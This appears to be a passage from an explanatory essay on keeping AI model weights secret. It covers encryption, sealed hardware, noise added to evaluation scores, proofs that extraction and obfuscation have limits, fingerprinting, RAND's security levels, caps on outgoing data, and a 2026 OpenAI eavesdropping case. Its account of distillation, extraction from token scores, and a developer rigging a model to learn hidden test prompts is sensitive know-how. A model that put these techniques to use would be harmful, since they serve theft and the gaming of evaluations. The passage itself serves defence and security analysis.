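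Homomorphic encryption would not prevent distillation from a public service, which answers millions of prompts and has to let its customers read the answers. A distiller would send encrypted prompts, decrypt the answers and train a student model on them as before. Schnabl and colleagues list extraction through prompts as a gap in their design.

Some encrypted services could make extraction easier. Choosing the next token under encryption is difficult, so a designer might return the scores for all tokens and let the customer's computer choose. Researchers used such scores to recover the final layer of OpenAI's models.

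Encryption can also make distillers harder to detect. Companies look for suspicious prompts, such as requests to translate hidden reasoning, but with homomorphic encryption they couldn't read the prompts. They could still count requests and compare accounts. With sealed hardware, a detection program can check prompts inside the enclave and release only a warning.

Sealed hardware can protect a model's weights from thieves. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, written with the security firm Pattern Labs, describes a design for keeping customers' data and the model confidential while the model runs. An intruder who broke into such a server would find only encrypted weights.

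The output needs more attention when evaluators examine a model's internal activity, for example to look for knowledge that the developer claims to have removed. A list of 4,096 internal values at 16 bits each contains 65,536 bits, thousands of times more than a score. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes an enclave that gives evaluators selected measurements but not the raw weights, and limits how much data can leave. According to the proposal, the enclave technology is ready, but the part that takes the measurements still has to be built and tested.

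### Adding noise to the score

An evaluator can combine sealed computation and DP because they solve different problems. The program inside the enclave computes the exact score, adds noise and releases only the noisy score. It has to add the noise before the result leaves the enclave, since anyone who received the exact score could keep it.

An enclave can keep test prompts hidden, but the published result can still reveal something about them. Suppose the test counts harmful replies to 1,000 prompts, and a dishonest developer wants to know whether any prompt mentions a particular chemical. The developer loads a model rigged to give an obviously harmful reply to any prompt containing the chemical's name and to refuse all others. If the published count is 1 instead of 0, the developer knows that a prompt contains the name.

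With ε = 0.1, the program adds Laplace noise with a scale of ten replies. Any published count is then at most 1.11 times as likely if one prompt contains the name as if none does, so the developer learns almost nothing. If 200 prompts contain the name, the count will be near 200 and the subject of the test will be obvious. Each run adds to the total ε, so the two sides also need to limit the number of runs. This is easy in OpenMined's system, where the enclave runs nothing until both sides have approved it.

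The noise's privacy guarantee doesn't cover the weights, because it applies to pairs of tests that differ in one question and are run on the same model. Even an exact score reveals at most ten bits about the weights, so the developer would gain little from reducing that. If the enclave also releases the model's replies, the evaluator can train a model on them, however much noise the program adds to the score.

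## Can the weights have a secrecy guarantee of their own?

An owner could ask for any of three guarantees. The first is that nobody can make a functional copy of the model, but no service that answers without limit can guarantee this. The second is that someone who holds the model as a program learns no more than a customer does, but cryptographers have proved that no general method can make a program reveal only its answers. The third is that the weight file never leaves the owner's machines. This is more realistic, but it depends on engineering rather than a proof, and customers can still collect enough text to train a copy.

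### Ruling out functional copies

Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, define what it would mean to rule out copies. They consider an owner who lets customers run a protected model file on their own computers but requires a separate permission for each input. The definition takes the form of a game:

1. The attacker receives the protected file and permissions for N inputs.
2. The attacker builds a model M′ that runs without permission.
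3. A referee draws a new input x of the kind customers send.
4. The attacker wins if d(M′(x), M(x)) ≤ τ, where M is the original model, d measures the difference between two answers, and τ is a difference too small to matter.

The file is secure at a given level if no attacker with computing time t can win the game with more than a set probability. The game compares answers rather than weights, so a distilled student model counts as a copy.

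Cheng and colleagues prove that no protection of this kind can be perfect against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited permissions. If the model accepts only a finite number of inputs, the attacker asks about every one and stores the answers in a table, which copies the model exactly. Otherwise, the attacker sends random inputs of the kind customers send, then searches a family of models that includes the original for the one that best fits the N answers. With probability at least 1 − δ, that model's average squared error on new inputs is at most

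C · √((v + ln(1/δ))/N),

where C is a constant and v, the pseudo-dimension, measures how flexible the family is. Families with more weights usually have a larger v. The error approaches zero as N grows.

The argument uses only the model's answers, so sealing the hardware or encrypting the weights does not affect it. Nobody could build the table for a language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts. Fitting a model to a sample of answers is realistic, and distillation is a rough version of this.

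### Limiting the number of answers

The same formula shows how many answers are enough. The attacker's error is at most e once

N ≥ C² · (v + ln(1/δ))/e².

Cheng and colleagues conclude that an owner has to keep N below a limit of this form. But staying below the limit doesn't make a model safe. The two-input linear model from the discussion of extraction has v = 3. With C = 1 and e = 0.01, the formula gives a limit of more than 30,000 answers, yet three exact answers completely recovered that model.

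The formula also gives little information about copiers who start from a model that already knows language. DeepSeek greatly improved its smaller model's mathematics with only one example for every 40,000 weights. A useful limit would have to come from experiments with the best known copying methods and apply to all customers together. An evaluation with a few thousand prompts could stay below such a limit, but a popular public service could not.

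### Limiting the attacker's computing power

Answers can contain enough information to determine a secret without anyone being able to compute the secret from them. A few messages and their encrypted versions may be enough to determine a 128-bit key, but finding the key by trying every possibility would take up to 3.4 × 10³⁸ attempts. The time limit t in the definition allows for this kind of protection.

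A trained model is a poor candidate for a secrecy guarantee of its own. The owner found the weights by fitting examples with a feasible amount of computing, and a copier can use the same training methods with the model's own answers as extra examples. Matching the original in every respect might still take as much computing as the original training, which would make copying expensive but not infeasible in the way that guessing a cryptographic key is.

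An owner can also make customers do computing work for each answer. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) describes a service that makes a customer's computer solve a puzzle before it can read an answer. The puzzles get harder as the account seems to have extracted more information. The service estimates this with the privacy accounting from PATE, a DP method in which many models vote on each answer and the privacy loss is smaller the more they agree. The puzzles increased a copier's computing work by up to 100 times and at most doubled an ordinary user's, while the answers stayed exact. The service uses DP to measure leakage, which doesn't guarantee that copying will fail.

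The extra cost would hardly deter a company. If each answer took 100 seconds of processor time at five cents per hour, the puzzles for the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February would cost about $22,000. Someone with many accounts might pay less, because a puzzle's difficulty depends on what each account has extracted.

### Defences that only watch the questions

Companies also try to recognise copiers by the questions they send. A theorem from 2023 limits what a defence can achieve if it looks only at those questions. Such a defence must let honest customers use the model freely and stop anyone who is copying it. If a defence did both, and the model was hard to learn from honest customers' questions, the owner would have a proof that nobody could extract the model.

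The theorem concerns models that a small decision tree can compute. A decision tree is a series of checks, such as "is the income above $50,000?", that leads to an answer. For these models, no efficient defence can meet both requirements:

1. A copier can choose questions that no efficient program can distinguish from an honest customer's.
2. A defence that admits honest customers therefore admits these questions too.
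3. The copier knows the hidden pattern behind the questions and can use it to reconstruct the model from the answers.

The proof assumes that a problem called learning parity with noise is very hard. The problem is to find a hidden string of bits from clues, some of them wrong, about whether various selections of the bits contain an odd or even number of ones.

The theorem rules out a general proof of security that relies only on monitoring the questions users ask, but it does not show that copiers can always distil a language model unnoticed. Companies have other evidence, such as the IP addresses and shared infrastructure that Anthropic used to trace distillers.

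### A program that reveals only its answers

An owner might instead give customers the model in a form they can run but not understand. Cryptographers call this obfuscation. Hospitals could then use the model on private records without sending those records to the owner, and a thief who took the file would learn no more about the weights than a customer would.

In work first presented in 2001, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, define an ideal version called a virtual black box. An obfuscator O turns a program P into a program O(P) that gives the same answers and is not much larger or slower. For every efficient attacker A who reads O(P), there must be an efficient simulator S that can only send inputs to P, such that

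|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S^P = 1]| is negligible.

An output of 1 can mean "yes" to any yes-or-no question about the program, such as whether its first weight is positive. The definition therefore requires that nobody can learn more by reading the program than by using it.

Barak and colleagues prove that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program. They choose a secret input α and a secret output β, each k bits long, and write two small programs:

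- **C** returns β if its input is α, and zero otherwise.
- **D** takes another program as its input, runs it on α, and returns 1 if the result is β. Otherwise it returns 0.

Someone who holds both programs can run D on C and get 1, however well the owner has obfuscated them. D returns 0 for a program that always returns zero, so the holder can tell that program from C. Someone who can only send inputs can't tell them apart, because they would have to guess α to get anything but zero from C. At k = 128, a trillion guesses would succeed with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻²⁷. Combining C and D with a switch gives a single program that no obfuscator can protect.

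The proof works because a program is a short description of everything it does, and whoever holds the program can give that description to other programs as input. A customer who only sees answers has no such description. If programs accept only inputs of a fixed length, the obfuscated C might be too long for D, but Barak and colleagues solve this with a more complicated construction.

They also rule out obfuscators that change a few of the program's answers. Restricting the method to neural networks would not avoid the problem either, because under common assumptions, such as the difficulty of factoring large numbers, the result holds for circuits with a fixed number of layers of threshold gates. A threshold gate adds up its inputs and switches on above a certain level, much like a simple neuron.

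Barak and colleagues acknowledge that their counterexamples are contrived. The proof leaves open whether somebody could obfuscate one particular language model.

Even a perfect virtual black box would not protect a model that customers can learn from its answers. Barak and colleagues call such programs "trivially obfuscatable". The owner of the linear model f(x) = 5 + 3x₁ − 2x₂ could publish this formula and still satisfy the definition, because any customer could find it with three questions. Obfuscating a language model might hide its exact weights, but distillers would still have the answers they train on.

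### Weaker forms of obfuscation

Indistinguishability obfuscation requires less. If two programs of the same size always give the same answers, nobody should be able to tell their obfuscated versions apart. This would hide which of several equivalent sets of weights the owner started with, such as sets that differ only in the order of the neurons. It doesn't guarantee that anything all the equivalent programs reveal will stay hidden.

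The obfuscated file would also be a working model, so the owner would still have to control its use. Cheng and colleagues propose adding a permission check to the model before obfuscating it. The obfuscated program gives a real answer only if the user supplies the owner's digital signature for that input, and otherwise returns noise.

According to one argument, nobody could remove the check from the obfuscated program, because any method that did so would also have to work on an equivalent program in which the check and the model are inseparable. The proof assumes, without showing, that such a program exists. A different proof might avoid this assumption, but customers with enough permissions could still train a copy of the model on its answers.

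Indistinguishability obfuscation is also far too slow for large models, and Cheng and colleagues present it as a theoretical reference point. The obfuscation that companies use for ordinary software renames parts of a program or adds false branches. It barely slows the program, but it has no proof of security, and a determined attacker can undo it.

The system that Cheng and colleagues tested detects misuse afterwards. They fine-tune a model to give secret responses to secret prompts, called fingerprints. Companies that host the model agree to report every use and deposit money as security. Inspectors then send the secret prompts to public services. If a host leaves a fraction α of its queries unreported, n fingerprints expose it with probability

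1 − (1 − α)ⁿ.

If a host hides 5% of its queries, 100 fingerprints give a 99.4% chance of detection. A model with about seven billion weights could hold around 1,000 fingerprints with almost no loss of accuracy, and about half or more of them survived ordinary fine-tuning. However, inspectors cannot test a copy that its holder uses only in private. DP training might also weaken the fingerprints, as it weakened backdoor watermarks.

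### Keeping the weight file in place

Most owners of secret models keep the weights on their own servers and try to prevent theft. A thief avoids the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4, according to the US research organisation RAND (2024). RAND also cites an estimate that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers they should stop. SL1 is meant to stop amateurs, and SL3 organised cybercriminals and insiders. A system at SL4 can probably stop most standard operations by leading state hacking groups. At SL5, an owner could plausibly claim to stop most top-priority operations by the few most capable states. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a co-author's company, identifies 38 distinct kinds of attack that the levels have to address.

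These levels are much less precise than a DP guarantee. Words such as "probably" and "most" reflect interviews with more than 30 experts, and no formula gives the chance of a theft. Some of the experts thought the measures for SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder the most capable states. Strength in one area can't make up for a gap in another, so a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly protected server could defeat all the other measures.

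RAND's most urgent recommendations include keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and giving fewer people access. At SL4, the owner isolates the storage, bans personal devices nearby and maintains four independent layers of security. SL5 requires eight layers, supervision of everyone who enters, and answers that always take the same time to compute, so that their timing reveals nothing.

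In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible at the time and suggested that critical measures might take about five years to develop. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, the SL5 Task Force has been building prototypes and working on a standard that companies could adopt.

Outsiders have little evidence of which level any developer has reached. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says developers don't state their level publicly, but estimates that most leading developers have roughly completed SL2 and are moving into SL3, and that a few may have started on SL4.

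The experts RAND interviewed agreed overwhelmingly that sealed hardware was an important next step, though it was not ready for production in mid-2024. By 2026, Google DeepMind had run a commercial model on such hardware in OpenMined's pilot.

RAND also recommends developing a more specialised device. Hardware security modules already use cryptographic keys on request without ever releasing them. A similar device for AI would accept a prompt and return an answer, with no command for reading out the weights.

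### What a cap on outgoing data stops

A large model's size makes it easier to protect. A trillion weights at one byte each fill 1 terabyte. SL4 therefore includes a limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. The hardware enforces this limit, so an intruder who controls only the software can't raise it.

A server that writes 10,000 tokens per second for customers, at about four bytes per token, sends 40 kilobytes per second, or 3.5 GB per day. If the owner caps its output at that rate, sending out the weight file would take 289 days even if the server sent nothing else, so the owner would have months to notice.

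The table compares the file with the text that copiers collect. It assumes 1,000 tokens for each exchange or training example.

| Data | Size | Time at 40 kilobytes per second |
|---|---|---|
| A trillion one-byte weights | 1,000 GB | 289 days |
| 151 million exchanges, the number Anthropic attributed to Alibaba | 604 GB | 175 days |
| 16 million exchanges, the number Anthropic reported in February | 64 GB | 19 days |
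| 800,000 examples, the number DeepSeek used for fine-tuning | 3.2 GB | 22 hours |

A cap gives a mathematical guarantee for the exact weights. Under maximal leakage, an output of B bits can multiply anyone's chance of guessing a secret by at most 2^B. The 64 GB of text contain 512 billion bits, while the weight file contains 8 trillion. If the weights were completely random, someone with all that text would still have practically no chance of guessing them. Real weights are not completely random, and a version compressed to four bits per weight would be half the size, so the owner should base the cap on the smallest version that still works well.

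However, a functional copy doesn't require the exact weights. Even if the cap is low enough that sending the weight file would take more than nine months, the server could send as much text as DeepSeek's 800,000 examples in less than a day. The cap has to allow this traffic because the server exists to answer customers.

One limit for a whole service would be even less effective. A company that sends a billion 1,000-token answers a day sends 4 TB, four times the size of the file. The owner therefore has to set limits for individual machines and combine them with monitoring.

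RAND reports a heated debate about such caps. Some experts considered them extremely useful and easy to reconcile with legitimate use, while others called them ineffective and very disruptive. Both views may be right for different machines. A very tight cap causes little disruption on a server that only stores weights, because it rarely needs to send anything, but a server that answers customers needs a much looser cap.

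### The recording device at OpenAI

Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device in one of its San Francisco offices, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). The company saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights.

The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October, and the Department of Justice announced the charge four days later, according to Radar Digital's *FBI arrests OpenAI engineer over listening device in executive room* (2026). Officials say the device was meant to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

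A cap on outgoing data does not stop a microphone from recording what staff say. An hour of speech at 150 words per minute is about 9,000 words, or roughly 50 kilobytes as text, and it could include a new way to train models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, while knowledge of methods is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power that language models needed to reach a given performance, so a rival could gain a lot from learning one. The paper's main recommendation is to divide such knowledge so that few people know a complete method.
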